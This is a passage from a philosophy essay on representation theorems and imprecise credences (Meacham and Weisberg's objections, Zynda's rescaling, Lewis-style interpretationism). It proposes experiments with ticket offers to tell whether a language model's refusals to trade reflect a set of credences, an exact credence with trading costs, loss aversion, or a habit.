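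Meacham and Weisberg use Sherlock Holmes to illustrate the gap between the credences a representation theorem assigns to an agent and the credences the agent has. After a blow to the head, Holmes acquires the credences and utilities of his enemy Moriarty, but his preferences stay the same. He now wants to endanger Irene Adler and believes that a certain act would do so, yet he prefers the act that keeps her safe. Because his preferences haven't changed, the theorem still assigns him his old credences and utilities. Meacham and Weisberg criticize theorems that yield one probability function, but their objection also applies to theorems that yield a set. Bewley's theorem shows that certain incomplete preferences match the unanimity rule for some set of probability functions, but it doesn't show that the agent has such a set.

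If the link between preferences and credences is an empirical claim, the evidence is against it, because people regularly violate the axioms. If it is a definition, that evidence can't refute it, but it is uninteresting. Meacham and Weisberg describe people who will cross town to save $10 on $50 worth of groceries but not on a $2,295 computer. A theorist can explain this by adding a love of bargains to these people's utilities, but then utility is "just the residue of preference once belief is factored out". A representor could become a similar residue if the interpreter defined it as whatever set of probabilities accounts for the refusals.

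Lyle Zynda accepts part of the objection. If a probability function *p* fits an agent's preferences, so do many functions that aren't probabilities, when paired with a different decision rule. One is 1/(1 − *p*) − 2, which turns 0.5 into 0 and 0.9 into 8. These functions rank propositions in the same order as *p*. Zynda concludes that only the features common to all of them are real. An agent really does think one proposition likelier than another, but the numbers are a convention, like a temperature scale. Meacham and Weisberg reply that a ranking isn't enough, since we also need to say that an agent thinks one thing *much* likelier than another, or that one person is more confident than another.

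Imprecise credences largely survive Zynda's proposal. A system might think R likelier than a known 30% chance and less likely than a known 60% chance, but have no view about how R compares with a known 45% chance. These are all facts about comparisons. Renaming the numbers also relabels the known chances, so the gap in the system's comparisons remains. The proposal does remove any basis for saying how wide the gap is, for example that a range of 0.40 to 0.50 is wider than one of 0.90 to 0.95.

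Interpretationists have a different reply, which doesn't depend on the theorems. Elliott (2021), in *Representation Theorems and Radical Interpretation*, defends David Lewis's claim that an agent's evidence and choices always fit many rival systems of belief and desire. Lewis therefore added a requirement of eligibility, which rules out systems that aren't genuinely possible, however well they fit. He also identified a belief by the role that kind of state typically plays, so a state can keep its content even when it plays an unusual role in one individual. Elliott thinks the theorems probably have little direct relevance to interpretation. Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, likewise sees no reason to assume that a function constructed from preferences matches the agent's degrees of belief.

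On this view, a cash machine isn't a teller just because it can be represented as one. The interpretation fails outside a few transactions, whereas a teller would also answer a question about the weather or leave during a fire. A representor, the set of credence functions attributed to an agent, should meet the same standard. An interpreter who infers one from refusals at nine prices has so far only restated those refusals. An interpreter who uses it to predict swaps, purchases of information and responses to evidence has a reason to regard it as more than a summary.

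The case of Holmes is harder for interpretationists. Those who consider only dispositions to behave must deny that it is possible, provided that everything else he would say or do also stays the same. Meacham and Weisberg anticipate this denial and answer that it adds an assumption connecting belief with preference. They are right, and the assumption is interpretationism itself, which needs its own defense. Lewis's version of interpretationism can allow the case, because Holmes may be in a brain state that, in most people, plays the role of Moriarty's beliefs.

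Attributing credences may also explain an agent's choices by giving its reasons. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, James Joyce objects that strict behaviorism can't make sense of such explanations. Saying that a system declined a trade because its evidence doesn't settle whether R is likelier than a 45% chance gives a reason, while saying that it declined because it declines middling prices does not. The first explanation also implies that better evidence would lead the system to trade. Whether a language model has reasons in this sense is as disputed as whether it has beliefs, but this implication can be tested either way.

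### Predictions that rivals don't share

Meacham and Weisberg propose a useful standard for approximate models, that no other theory at the same level of abstraction should describe the phenomena better. For a representor, the competing theories are an exact credence with a cost of trading, an exact credence with loss aversion, and a plain habit. To compare them, the interpreter needs new choices for which they make different predictions.

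Suppose a system declines the R ticket at prices from $0.35 to $0.55. Four explanations fit equally well. The system may have a representor from 0.35 to 0.55. It may have an exact credence of 0.45 and trade only when it expects to gain more than $0.10. It may have the same credence and weigh losses one and a half times as heavily as gains. Or it may always decline prices in that band. The interpreter next offers a ticket that pays $1 if R is false. The interpreter then reports that a test came back positive, which is twenty times more likely if R is true than if R is false, and offers the R ticket again.

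| Explanation | Declined prices, ticket against R | Declined prices, R ticket after the test |
|---|---|---|
| Representor | 0.45–0.65 | 0.92–0.96 |
| Exact credence, cost of trading | 0.45–0.65 | 0.84 and above |
| Exact credence, loss aversion | 0.45–0.65 | 0.92–0.96 |
| Habit of declining certain prices | 0.35–0.55 | 0.35–0.55 |

The interpreter can detect the habit by offering the ticket against R, and the cost of trading by offering the R ticket at $0.90 after the test, which a system with that cost would decline and one with the representor would buy. No evidence of this kind can distinguish the representor from loss aversion. Loss aversion of this form shifts the odds at which the system trades by a factor of 1.5 in each direction, and the test multiplies all the odds by 20, so the two explanations still predict the same choices. The interpreter still needs tickets with known odds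 to tell them apart.

A larger experiment could extend Smolin and Wilder's design by allowing the model to decline. The interpreter would collect its responses to offers on many propositions, fit both an exact credence with errors and a lower and upper probability to half of them, and test how well each predicts the other half. The second half should include formats not used in the fitting, such as swaps and menus of three options. If the lower and upper probabilities still predicted no better than the exact credence, the interpreter would have no reason to prefer the set of credences.

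A model's fitted range for a proposition should also be wide when the prompt contains little evidence and shrink as the interpreter adds more, at least for evidence that has the same bearing on the proposition under every member of the set. If the width instead depends on the length of the prompt or the topic of the question, the representor may fit every individual record and still be the wrong explanation of the refusals.
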